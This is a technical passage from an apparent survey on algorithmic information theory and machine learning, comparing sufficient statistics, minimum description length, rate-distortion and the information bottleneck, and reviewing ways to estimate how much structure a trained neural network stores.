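The original proof covers agents that act deterministically and observe their whole environment. Cifuentes extends it to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments they only partly observe. Another new result needs far fewer goals, because each goal combines only two alternatives.

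These theorems show that the agent contains the information, but not that it stores the information compactly. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and situation would also reveal the probabilities. The theorems therefore support correspondence, in the sense that the world is in the model, but leave minimality open. They do not apply directly to a network that predicts Othello moves, because it pursues no goals that an experimenter can vary.

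### Which model of which world?

Researchers do not agree on what these tests should look for. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* reports that a panel of prominent researchers at an April 2025 workshop on world models gave substantially different answers when asked what they meant by the term. In reinforcement learning the term covers the effects of actions, while researchers who study language models usually mean only representations of the world's state. For developers of video generators, the main task is to predict the next frame, often without explicit actions.

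The four conditions can fit each of these meanings, but the result depends on the choice of X and W. If X includes actions and their consequences, the model has to cover them, but if X is only a record of what happened, a network can pass the test without being able to predict what a different action would have done. The survey *World Models* adds that a world model only has to reproduce the aspects of the world needed for prediction and control.

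There may also be several good models of the same world. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how far one can simplify a simulated world without any agent inside it noticing. It finds a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, so no single model is best in every respect.

Suppose a robot turns over cards from a shuffled deck, sees only whether each card is red or black, and reshuffles before the deck runs out. A model of the deck has about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> states, one for each order of the 52 cards. But the robot's best prediction depends only on how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle, which gives at most 27 × 27 = 729 states. Merging all states that lead to the same predictions reduces every optimal predictor to the same model, the smallest one that uses ordinary probabilities. Some worlds have an even smaller model if we allow negative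 "probabilities", but nobody could observe its states or easily interpret them.

A program that shuffles a simulated deck is also short, so the model with the fewest states may not have the shortest description. In this case the computing budget favors the counts, because they give the probability of the next color in one division, while a program working from the orders of the whole deck would have to add up an astronomical number of cases. A network could therefore meet all four conditions on this task with two counters and no representation of the order of the cards.

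## How does the split differ from minimum description length and rate-distortion?

Two older ideas, the minimum description length principle (MDL) and rate-distortion theory, resemble the first two of the four conditions. MDL also involves finding a short two-part code, and rate-distortion theory also separates the details worth keeping from the rest. Either might seem to make the split into a model part and a residual part unnecessary.

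### The same total, a different question

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced minimum description length (MDL) in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives the principle that the shortest description of the data best explains it. Rissanen's original version picks the theory that gives the shortest two-part code. Grünwald and Vitányi note that Rissanen started informally from Kolmogorov complexity but did not know about algorithmic sufficient statistics.

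MDL minimizes the two-part sum to choose a model, while algorithmic statistics examines how the sum divides between its two parts. If we measure lengths by Kolmogorov complexity, MDL picks a set S that minimizes K(S) + log|S|. For the noisy pattern, the three sufficient models tie, so MDL gives no reason to prefer the 30-bit model to the other two. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore regard the minimal sufficient statistic as a refinement of this idealized MDL.

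The tie is harmless when compressing x is the only goal, but it matters a great deal for testing whether a network has stored its data, because the two Othello networks also had almost equal totals.

We can break the tie by charging a price λ for each bit of the model:

$$F(\lambda) = \min_S \,[\, \lambda K(S) + \log|S| \,]$$

Idealized MDL sets λ, the weight on each bit of the model, to 1, and coarse sophistication sets it to 2. For any λ from just above 1 to about 1,400, the 30-bit model of the noisy pattern gives the lowest total. Below 1, the model containing only x gives the lowest total. Above about 1,400, describing even the pattern adds more to the total than it removes.

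Kolpakov (2026), in *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions*, studies the same trade-off for practical models, replacing K(S) with a computable measure of complexity and log|S| with the training loss. Suppose we draw models at random, favoring those with a low penalized sum. If only the two best models matter, the complexity of the models we draw varies most at the penalty weight where those two have equal sums. For the noisy pattern, MDL's weight of 1 is such a point. Kolpakov also concludes that F determines the whole structure function, but the proof swaps a minimum with a maximum, which is valid only if the structure function is convex. A model above the straight line between a simpler and a more complex one never has the lowest penalized sum at any weight.

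Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity the dual of minimum description length (MDL). Epiplexity compares data sets for a fixed computing budget, whereas MDL compares models for a fixed data set. Finzi and colleagues minimize the same kind of total as MDL does, but they need its two terms separately.

### Codes without a model part

Practical versions of MDL replace Kolmogorov complexity with a code for a limited class of models, such as Markov chains or polynomials. The models' parameters are usually real numbers, which a two-part code has to round. With n observations, sampling error is about 1/√n, so there is little point in greater precision, and each parameter takes about ½ log n bits. In the noisy pattern, the flip rate takes about 7.4 bits and the flips themselves take 8,592.

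*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls this form "crude" MDL. Refined versions use universal codes, which represent a whole class of models by a single probability distribution. A universal code is nearly as short as the code from whichever member of the class fits the data best.

The simplest example is the Bayesian mixture, which averages the members of the class, each with a weight w(θ) chosen in advance. If the class is finite or countable, its code is never longer than a two-part code with the same weights:

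$$\log \frac{1}{\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,p_\theta(x)} \;\le\; \min_\theta \left[\, \log \frac{1}{w(\theta)} + \log \frac{1}{p_\theta(x)} \,\right]$$

The inequality holds because the sum on the left contains the term that the two-part code selects, along with all the others. Suppose a class has 1,024 members with equal weights, all of which fit the data equally well. A two-part code uses ten bits to name one of them, which records an arbitrary choice and no information about the data. The mixture doesn't need those bits. Total log loss equals code length, so the mixture is also the better predictor.

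Another universal code, normalized maximum likelihood, starts from the probability that the best-fitting member gives to the data. These probabilities add up to more than 1 over all possible strings, because each string gets to pick its own favorite, so the code divides by their sum:

$$p_{\text{NML}}(x) = \frac{\max_\theta p_\theta(x)}{\sum_y \max_\theta p_\theta(y)}$$

The logarithm of the denominator is the complexity of the class. Each string's code is exactly this much longer than the code from the class member that fits the string best, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess. For 30,000 coin tosses with an unknown bias, the excess is about 7.8 bits, so the flips in the noisy pattern take about 8,600 bits in total. Prequential codes, which encode each item with a model fitted to the items before it, can be nearly as short.

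None of these codes has a point where the model ends and the data begin. The 7.8 bits are the extra code length from not knowing in advance which coin will fit best, and they don't describe the flip rate. They would be the same for a string of 30,000 zeros, so they measure how varied the class is rather than how much structure a particular string has.

When MDL compares several classes, it keeps some of the two-part form, minimizing the bits needed to name a class plus the length of the data under that class's universal code. This could determine how many previous bits a Markov chain should depend on, but it wouldn't isolate the chain's probabilities. That omission would be serious for neural networks, since almost everything a network learns is in its parameter values. A mixture over all settings of the weights might predict better than any single network, but it would have no model part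 to compare with the rules of Othello.

Grünwald and Roos show that, for well-behaved classes with k parameters, all the main universal codes are about (k/2) log n bits longer than the best-fitting member's code. The result covers models of coin flips, normal distributions and similar families. It doesn't justify estimating a network's model part by counting its weights.

### What MDL guarantees

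MDL keeps useful guarantees when the model class is small enough to compute with. Grünwald and Vitányi cite a theorem by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover showing that if the data come from a distribution in the class, two-part MDL eventually finds that distribution, and a reasonably small sample is enough. The proof requires measuring each model's complexity by its length in a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. With other measures of complexity, the method can keep choosing models that are too complex no matter how much data it gets.

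Preferring short descriptions is a strategy for learning and doesn't require the world to be simple. Grünwald and Vitányi stress that simple models are the better choice for small samples even when a very complex process generated the data. In the example of the eight planets, MDL would likewise select separate orbits until there were enough observations for the law of gravitation to shorten the total description.

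The theorem assumes that the true distribution is in the class, which is unlikely for a network trained on human writing. Grünwald and Roos report that unmodified MDL and Bayesian methods can both perform poorly when every model in the class is wrong. Normalized maximum likelihood has a worst-case guarantee that does not assume a true model, but the guarantee is only that its code will be nearly as short as that of the best model in the class, so the code will be bad if every model in the class is bad.

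Restricting the class also means that the measure of information is no longer absolute. As Grünwald and Vitányi put it, the amount of information in a string is then relative to a class of description methods. It is still defined for an individual string, without assuming a random source.

### Descriptions that lose detail

All the codes so far let a receiver recover the data exactly. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon also founded, deals with descriptions too short for that, such as a compressed sound file that omits frequencies nobody can hear. One first chooses a distortion measure d(x, y), which gives the cost of receiving y in place of x. The rate-distortion function is the smallest number of bits per symbol that keeps the average distortion at or below D:

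$$R(D) = \min_{p(y \mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)] \le D} I(X;Y)$$

Here I is mutual information, and the minimum is over all ways of choosing Y at random given X. If distortion is the share of wrong bits, R(D) for fair coin flips is 1 minus the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability D. If we tolerate 5% errors, each flip takes about 0.714 bits, and 30,000 flips take about 21,400.

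That figure describes the source. An individual string may be far easier to approximate, so Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, study a separate function for each string:

$$r_x(D) = \min_y \{\, K(y) \;:\; d(x,y) \le D \,\}$$

For the noisy pattern, the clean repetition of 011 is within 5% of x and takes only about 20 bits to describe. Halving the errors to 2.5% increases the description length to about 3,560 bits, and removing them increases it to 8,622. A fair coin could have produced this string, although the chance is tiny, and Shannon's function for a fair coin would not show how simple the string is.

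Shannon's formula measures the information that Y carries about X, while the individual version measures all the information in y. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that this makes little difference. For any y within the allowed distortion, some string at about the same distortion has complexity at most the information y shares with x, up to a logarithmic term. The best descriptions therefore contain almost no information that isn't about x, as is also true of sets in algorithmic statistics.

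Grünwald and Vitányi connect the individual and probabilistic theories by taking expectations. For many common sources, the average of the individual curves is close to Shannon's curve, but the curve for a single string can be very different. One string in *Rate Distortion and Denoising* has a curve with a nearly flat stretch, where raising the permitted share of wrong bits from one sixth to one third barely shortens the description.

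### The structure function as a rate-distortion curve

To get Kolmogorov's structure function from this theory, let the description of x be a finite set S and define the distortion as

$$d(x,S) = \begin{cases} \log|S| & \text{if } x \in S \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The distortion is the number of bits still missing once we know S, so the smallest distortion achievable with α bits is the structure function h<sub>x</sub>(α).

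Conversely, any distortion measure defines a ball around each string y, the set of all strings within distortion D of y. If D is 5% of 30,000 bits, each ball has about 2<sup>8,592</sup> members. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that, under mild conditions, finding the simplest y within distortion D of x amounts to finding the simplest ball of that size that contains x. So choosing a distortion measure also means choosing a restricted class of sets. For example, counting wrong bits allows only balls of strings that differ from y in a limited number of places, while treating strings as numbers and measuring the distance between them allows only intervals.

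They also extend their best-fit theorem to such classes. Among balls of a given size that contain x, the simplest is also the one in which x is most typical, up to a logarithmic term. They write that they did not expect this to hold for arbitrary distortion measures.

### Removing noise by compression

The theorem suggests a way to clean up data. Suppose random noise flips up to 5% of the bits of a clean string y, producing x. We look for the simplest string x̂ within 5% of x. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that, with high probability, the ball of strings within 5% of x̂ is a sufficient statistic for x. The list of places where x and x̂ differ is then typical random noise, and x̂ is a good candidate for the clean string. It may not equal y, because a bit that breaks a pattern in y looks just like an error.

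de Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, tried this with a real compressor, similar to the common program bzip2, in place of Kolmogorov complexity. They searched for good descriptions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines a pool of candidates, and the searches took days or weeks. To estimate the minimal sufficient statistic, they picked the candidate with the shortest total code, counting the compressed candidate, the amount of distortion and the position of the noisy data among all objects at that distortion.

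| Data | Noise added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white image of a cross, 64 by 64 pixels | 377 of 4,096 pixels inverted | 3 wrong pixels |
| Grayscale picture of a mouse, 64 by 40 pixels | Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8 gray levels | A good likeness, slightly too simple |
| 733 bytes of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* | 68 random insertions, deletions and replacements | 46 errors |

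The cross worked best. The chosen candidate took about 260 bits, and no other candidate in the pool was closer to the clean image. A simple filter that inverted any pixel with at least five neighbors of the other color left 40 errors, nearly all along the edges of the cross, because it could not represent a long straight line.

In this experiment, the sufficient models did not tie as they do in theory, where moving noise into the model part leaves the total unchanged. The compressor needed 2,736 bits for the cross's noise, while a plain list of the inverted pixels would take about 1,810. Noise therefore took about one and a half times as many bits in the model part as in the residual part, which had much the same effect as setting λ to 1.5. The total rose as soon as the model began to store noise, so only one simple model gave the shortest code.

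For the mouse, the effect was too strong. The picture with the shortest code was simpler than the best one in the pool, and subtracting it from the original left visible light and dark patches. De Rooij and Vitányi attribute this to the compressor as well. They also suspect that its bias toward rectangles explains why the simplest pictures of the uncorrupted mouse image had rectangular shapes.

The method worked on the Wilde passage only when the compressor also had the rest of the novel's first two chapters. Without those chapters, the clean passage takes 3,344 bits and the corrupted one 3,835, so each error left in the text adds about 7 bits. With the chapters, the figures are 1,746 and 3,235, or about 22 bits per error. By a rough count, listing an error separately takes about 11 bits, so only with the chapters does treating the errors as noise take fewer bits than keeping them in the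 model. Of the 68 errors, the method corrected 26, left 20 alone and changed 22 to something else wrong. It also introduced 4 new ones. Some of the wrong changes were plausible English, such as "yearned" for "learned".

### What decides which details matter?

In rate-distortion theory, someone has to choose the distortion measure that determines which details matter. Sufficiency is appealing because the data determine this instead, since a detail belongs in the model part only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe.

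The two approaches can disagree sharply. In the experiment with the unspoiled mouse picture, the only sufficient model in the pool was the picture itself (about 7,995 bits), so by that standard it contained hardly any noise. Yet de Rooij and Vitányi found that the image did not look much worse until they had discarded more than half of its information, so much of its structure did not matter to a viewer.

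The noisy pattern can test whether the data still decide when we restrict the models. In each row of the following table, the model is the one with the shortest total code among those permitted:

| Permitted models | Model part | Residual part |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tosses of a biased coin | about 7 bits | about 28,000 bits |
| Markov chains that remember two bits | about 30 bits | about 14,700 bits |
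| Repeated patterns with random flips | about 30 bits | about 8,592 bits |

If the only available models are coins, the entire pattern counts as noise. The Markov chain captures part of the pattern. For example, after two 1s, it predicts a 0 with a probability of about 86%. But its two bits of memory cannot keep track of the position in the pattern when a flip occurs, so about 6,100 bits of avoidable loss remain.

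The data therefore only partly determine the split. The choice of model class determines which kinds of regularity can count as structure, just as a distortion measure does, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi's result about balls makes the resemblance exact in many cases. Within the class, the data still determine how much detail to keep. Nobody has to specify in advance that 5% of the bits may be wrong, because the total code length stops falling at that error rate.

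Another advantage is that code lengths from different model classes can be compared. The Markov chain's total is about 13,300 bits shorter than the coin's, so the chain captures real structure that the coin misses. Wrong pixels and distances between gray levels are different units, so no similar calculation shows which we should use to judge a picture.

Comparing everything in bits has its own drawback, because a network that omits the word "not" from a sentence may lose only a few bits, even though it has reversed the meaning. Someone who cares about such errors needs to give them extra weight, and the data don't determine that weight.

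### Language models as lossy compressors

The residual part makes a two-part code exact. If we discard it and keep only a language model's weights, we have a lossy description of the training text. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate lossy compression with a picture of rain. A sender with little capacity can transmit only that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. The receiver's picture has different drops but the same general properties as the original.

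The Othello network that encodes the rules compresses its training set in the same way. Its 10,000 bits are enough to generate 20 million new games that look just like the old ones, but hardly any of the originals will be among them. If we measure distortion by the number of moves that differ from the training games, this network does far worse than the one that stores the games. If we require only that the games be typical of random legal play, the first network meets the requirement and the second stores about three billion unnecessary bits. The ranking depends on which losses the distortion measure counts, so describing a language model as a lossy compressor without specifying what it may lose does not settle whether it has learned a world model.

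### The information bottleneck

A target variable can take the place of a distortion measure. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed this method, the information bottleneck, in 1999. Given data X and a target Y, one looks for a compressed representation Z of X that minimizes

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

β sets how many bits about X we are willing to keep for each bit about Y. Anything in X that is unrelated to Y counts as noise, however regular it is. If we keep all the information about Y, the smallest Z is a minimal sufficient statistic in Fisher's sense, with Y in place of the unknown parameter.

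The result depends heavily on the target Y. After 30 moves of the simplified Othello game, the list of moves carries 90 bits. If Y is only the next move, Z has to record which eight of the 60 playable squares are legal, which takes at most about 31 bits. Z can omit the color of every disc and merge all positions that allow the same eight moves. If Y is the rest of the game, Z also has to keep whatever affects later legal moves, which includes much more of the board. A network could therefore compress perfectly for predicting the next move without tracking the position.

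The bottleneck also differs from the split because it leaves out the length of the program that computes Z from X. I(X;Z) is the average information that Z holds about one input. Even with the right target, a network that works out the legal moves from the rules gets the same score as a complete lookup table if both produce the same Z for every input.

The main differences between these methods are as follows:

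| Method | What it minimizes | What it counts as noise | What one must choose beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient statistic | The model part, among models with about the shortest total | The position of the data within the model | A tolerance and a reference machine; in practice, a class of models |
| Two-part MDL | The total length | Whatever the chosen model leaves in the residual part | A class of models and a code for them |
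| One-part MDL | The total length under a universal code | Nothing separately | A class of models and, usually, weights for its members |
| Rate-distortion | The length of the description at a given distortion | Differences within the permitted distortion | A distortion measure and a permitted level; in Shannon's version, also a source |
| Information bottleneck | Information kept about the input, minus β times information about the target | Whatever has no bearing on the target | A target, a source and the value of β |

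## How can the structure stored in a trained network be measured?

The 10,000 bits for the rules of Othello were an assumption. For a real network, nobody knows the length of the shortest description of what it computes, so researchers have to estimate it. Some estimates come from the training run and others from the finished weights, and they can differ greatly for the same network.

### Why is the file size too large?

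A network with 100 million 32-bit weights takes up 3.2 billion bits even before training. The starting weights usually come from a pseudorandom generator, so a short program that contains the seed and the network's design can recreate them all. If the network then trains on ten sentences, adding those sentences and the training procedure to the program is enough to recreate the trained weights.

Compressing the finished weights usually doesn't recover this short description. According to *Requential Coding*, the weights typically lack the patterns that network compression programs use, such as many weights close to zero.

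A better approach is to describe the training instead of the weights. The receiver then has to repeat the training, which counts toward the computing budget. According to Finzi and colleagues, training N weights on D tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Encoding a data set with the trained network takes about two more operations per weight for each token in the set.

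### The area under the loss curve

The simpler way to describe training is a prequential code. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of tokens using the network's predictions, and both then train their copies on that batch before moving on to the next. At the end, the receiver has all the data and the same trained network as the sender.

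The message therefore describes the network and the data together. To estimate the network's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract the bits that the same data would take under the final network:

$$L_{\text{preq}} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_{\text{final}}(x_t)}{p_t(x_t)}$$

Here p<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the network gave to item x<sub>t</sub> just before training on it, and p<sub>final</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the final network gives it, so each of the n terms is the number of bits the final network would save on that item. On a graph of loss against tokens, the result is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

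Suppose a network trains once on a million tokens and ends with a loss of 3 bits per token:

| Tokens | Mean loss when first seen | Bits to encode them | Bits above the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | 6 bits | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Next 400,000 | 4 bits | 1,600,000 | 400,000 |
| Last 500,000 | 3.2 bits | 1,600,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 3.8 bits | 3,800,000 | 800,000 |

Encoding the data took 3.8 million bits during training and would take 3.0 million under the final network, so the model part is about 800,000 bits. An error of only 0.05 bits in the final loss would change this estimate by 50,000 bits.

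The estimate describes a training run, but researchers mostly use it to compare data sets. If the network sees each token only once, the estimate separates structure from noise fairly well. Memorizing a random token does not help the network predict the next one, so the loss on random data never falls and the area is zero. Data with a very simple pattern also give a small area, because the loss drops almost immediately.

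However, a network that learns more slowly gives a larger area. If the network in the example needed twice as many tokens for each of the first two stages, the estimate would rise to 1.5 million bits, even if the final network were the same. Finzi and colleagues therefore tune the training settings, network size and amount of training data to find the shortest total code within the computing budget.

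Even then, the estimate could be too high or too low, because it subtracts one upper bound (3.0 million bits) from another (3.8 million), and a better compressor might shorten either code. If the shortest joint description of the data and the network took 3.4 million bits, the model part would be 400,000 bits. If instead the data took only 2.6 million bits given the network, the model part would be 1.2 million bits. The subtraction also relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which places no limit on running time, so a program of the estimated length might run far too slowly for the budget.

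Overfitting causes a more serious error. Suppose the network trains repeatedly on the same million tokens until its training loss falls to 1 bit per token, while its loss on new text rises to 3.5 bits. The receiver already has the data, so the repeats add nothing to the message. Subtracting the training loss gives 2.8 million bits, of which about 2 million are details of particular tokens. Subtracting the loss on new text gives only 300,000 bits, although the network holds more information than before.

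*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* applied the estimate only to the five largest parts of a text collection because the smaller parts had too few tokens for a single pass.

The method takes little enough compute to use on many data sets. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which searches for programs that generate useful training data, trained a new 690,000-weight network on each program's data, with one pass over 40,000 sequences. Data with higher estimates tended to prepare networks better for predicting Wikipedia text, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between the estimate and the later prediction error. The final loss on the programs' data had almost no relation to that error.

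But the estimate distinguished broad sources of programs better than it ranked programs from a single search. In two of three searches, the program kept after the fifth round had a higher estimate than the final program, even though the final program led to better predictions.

### Replaying the training with a teacher

*Requential Coding* avoids the subtraction by constructing an actual code for a network. The method trains a teacher network, usually on the real data, and a student network that learns only from samples it generated itself.

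At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from a random seed that the receiver also has. The sender selects one by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution, and sends only its number. The receiver regenerates the batch with its own copy of the student and trains that copy on it, without needing the teacher or the real data.

The number takes about as many bits as the divergence between the teacher's distribution Q and the student's distribution P:

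$$\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

If the teacher gives the first of two possible symbols a probability of 3/4 and the student gives it 1/2, the divergence is about 0.19 bits. Encoding a particular symbol with the student's code would take 1 bit. The shorter message is enough because any random sample from the teacher will do, so the code can leave out the random details of the real data. For fair coin flips, the divergence is zero if the teacher and student both predict 50%.

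Adding up the steps gives the model part:

$$|P_{\text{req}}| \approx \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \text{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$$

Each message also has an average overhead of at most 2 log(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits, or about 25 bits for a batch with a KL divergence of 1,000 bits.

To measure the length, one can sample batches from the teacher, train the student on them and add up the divergences, without sending anything. *Requential Coding* estimates that this takes 2.33 times the computation and twice the memory of ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower in practice, partly because the teacher has to generate so many samples. Sending a network would be much harder, because the sender would need around 2<sup>1,000</sup> candidates to find a batch with a divergence of 1,000 bits. Splitting the batch into small blocks would reduce that number but make the code longer.

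The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, mainly because it compares the network with its final version from the start, while the requential method compares the student with a teacher that is only slightly ahead. In the example of a million tokens, the first 100,000 add 3 bits each, or 300,000 bits, to the prequential estimate. A teacher that stayed 0.2 bits per token ahead of the student throughout would give a requential total of about 200,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues report that the two methods usually rank data sets alike, especially when the data sets are of a similar kind. They recommend the prequential estimate for rough comparisons and the requential one when accuracy matters.

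The requential length also depends on the choice of teacher. Averaging the teacher's recent weights shortens the code, because the student no longer has to follow random fluctuations in the teacher's training. It also helps to periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it until it matches the old teacher's loss, because the new teacher is usually closer to the student.

The code describes the student, which only approximates the network trained on real data. Someone who has only a finished network can use it as the teacher and measure a student trained to imitate it. The code's length never decreases during training, so it includes whatever the student learned and later forgot.

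Like the prequential estimate, this method measures a training run, and it separates structure from noise only if the data do not repeat. If the teacher has memorized examples over many passes, the student learns some of them too, and this adds to the student's code length. *Requential Coding* therefore uses a single pass when it compares how much structure different data sets contain.

### Rounding and removing weights

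Quantization is the most common way to shorten a network's description when only the finished network is available. It rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, and the best methods need four bits per weight or fewer with little loss of accuracy. Pruning removes the weights that contribute least and stores only the rest.

Both methods measure the finished network and give a valid upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe it, but the bound still depends on the number of weights. Quantization needs at least one bit per weight, so a network with 100 million weights takes at least 100 million bits, even if it has learned only the 10,000-bit rules of Othello. In tests with networks of that size, *Requential Coding* produced codes shorter than four bits per weight on text and images. The codes were especially far below that level for images and for text read letter by letter.

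How far to round the weights depends on the amount of data. Rounding a million weights from 16 bits to four saves 12 million bits. If this raises the loss by 0.01 bits per token, it adds 10 million bits to the residual part for a billion tokens and 20 million for two billion. Rounding therefore shortens the total two-part code only for the smaller dataset.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) sets a fixed limit on the loss instead. The researchers round the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rises by 0.5, and record how many values per weight are still needed. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit in training, this rise adds about 0.72 bits per token, or 720 million bits for a billion tokens. The procedure is useful for comparing networks but does not find the best division into a model part and a residual part.

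This measure also only counts bits. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that a network that has memorized its data uses more of its capacity, and so tolerates less compression, than one with a general solution. But a network that has learned many rules would also tolerate less compression, and the bit count alone cannot distinguish it from one that has memorized its data.

### The local learning coefficient

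The earlier formula, which gives (k/2) log n extra bits for a simple model with k parameters and n observations, fails for neural networks because many changes to their weights hardly affect their predictions. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with such models, replaces k/2 with the learning coefficient, λ.

The coefficient describes how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. If V(ε) is the volume of the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

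$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda} \left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that matters much less than λ.

Take a model with two weights. If its excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with excess loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is w₁² alone, the second weight can take any value, so these settings form a strip of width 2√ε and λ is 1/2. Specifying the weights precisely enough to come within 1/1,024 of the lowest loss takes about ten bits in the first case and five in the second, ignoring a constant.

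Urdshals and colleagues turn this into a two-part code. They give shorter names to networks that occupy a larger volume, since those need less precise weights. With n observations, there is no point in making ε much smaller than 1/n, and the code exceeds the shortest possible one for the true distribution by

$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

If a network has a million weights and a coefficient of 10,000, and is trained on a million observations, its model part is about 200,000 bits. The formula for simple statistical models would give 10 million. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is unlikely for a language model.

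For a trained network, one estimates the coefficient near the final weights w*, and calls it the local learning coefficient. A sampling program moves the weights around at random, favoring settings that are close to w* and have a low loss. The estimate depends on the average rise in loss:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta \left[\, \mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*) \,\right]$$

L<sub>n</sub> is the average loss on n samples, and β sets how strongly the program favors a low loss. In the simplest case, each direction in which the loss curves upward adds one half to the estimate, and flat directions add nothing.

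Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with their rounding test on models from the Pythia family of language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points in training. In theory, the bits needed per weight should grow in proportion to the coefficient. The relationship was close to a straight line over a large range of training steps, with an R² of 0.98, although the fit left out some steps.

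They regard this as an independent check on the estimates, whose true values nobody knows for large language models. But both methods disturb the weights and record how the loss changes, so their results could agree and still be far from the length of the shortest description. The estimates also depend on the sampling program's settings, and Urdshals and colleagues list this dependence among the main limitations.

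The coefficient depends on both the trained network and the data used to calculate the loss. When that data is the training set, weights that store memorized examples contribute to the coefficient, because disturbing them raises the loss. A higher coefficient therefore means that the network has to be specified more precisely, whether it stores rules or examples.

### Looking for patterns in the weights

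Weights that must be stored with great precision can still have a short description. If a network's weights consisted of a million digits of π, rounding them might ruin the network, but a few lines of code could generate the digits. The block decomposition method is a way to detect patterns of this kind in the weights themselves.

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, apply it to networks whose weights have only two possible values. They cut each table of weights into blocks of four by four and calculate

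$$\text{BDM} = \sum_j \left[\, K_m(r_j) + \log n_j \,\right]$$

where r<sub>j</sub> is a pattern that occurs in n<sub>j</sub> blocks. K<sub>m</sub> is an estimate of the pattern's Kolmogorov complexity, based on how likely a random program is to produce it. If the same pattern fills 16 blocks, its complexity counts only once, plus four bits for the repeats.

Sakabe and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of five sizes to recognize handwritten digits. During training, the score followed the training loss more closely than the entropy of the blocks did. They take this as support for the idea that learning is a form of compression.

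The experiment can't show whether the score separates learning from memorizing. Sakabe and colleagues left out the last five training epochs (passes through the data) to avoid overfitting, because memorization can also lower the training loss. They also rescaled both the score and the loss before comparing them, so the result is about the shapes of the curves, not the number of bits.

The method has more basic problems. A block has only 16 bits, so the choice of programming language can affect its complexity more than the pattern of bits does. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's predictions, but it can change which weights share a block and therefore change the score.

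The formula also leaves out where each block goes. A table of a billion random weights would contain each of the 65,536 possible patterns about 950 times. Even if we allow 40 bits for every pattern, the score is about 3.3 million bits, but nearly all such tables need about a billion bits to describe. Sakabe and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses its advantage over entropy for large objects. They shrank the images to 10 by 10 pixels to keep the networks small, and the largest had about 21,600 weights.

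Kolpakov doubts that numerical approximations of Kolmogorov complexity are efficient enough for practical use at all.

### Curves of loss against complexity

Kolpakov's substitute for the structure function plots training loss against a computable measure of complexity. One has to train many models of different sizes to draw the curve, then look for the bend where they start fitting noise.

The position of the bend depends on how one measures complexity. In one experiment, Kolpakov fitted decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, to noisy points on a sine wave. For each of three complexity measures, Kolpakov varied the price of complexity and then picked the tree that did best on noise-free test data:

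| Complexity measure | Depth of the chosen tree | Error on noise-free data |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the tree | 8 | 1.21 |
| Size of the compressed file | 6 | 0.80 |
| Entropy of the data's spread over the tree's branches | 11 | 1.24 |

Only the file size is close to a description length. For neural networks, Kolpakov used a measure that combined the number and arrangement of connections with the learning rate and the number of training epochs. Adding noise to the data roughly doubled the complexity of the best network, although the underlying sine wave stayed the same. The curve describes a data set and a family of models together, but the complexity at its best point does not measure structure alone.

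### Estimates that can guide training

The area under a loss curve is known only when training ends, which is too late for choosing the training data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* therefore replaces the final loss with the current one and predicts how fast the area will grow. If the loss after n tokens follows the curve

$$L(n) = \epsilon + \beta n^{-\alpha}$$

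then one more token lowers the loss by about αβn<sup>−α−1</sup>. The line under the area moves down by that amount for all n tokens seen so far, so the area grows by

$$\frac{dS}{dn} = \alpha\,(L(n) - \epsilon)$$

With α = 0.3, a current loss of 4 bits and a lowest possible loss of 3, each new token adds about 0.3 bits of structure. Random data and data that the network has already mastered add nothing, because their loss is already as low as it can get. The full method, EpiSelect, also estimates how much training on one kind of text lowers the loss on the others, and favors the kinds with the largest expected gain.

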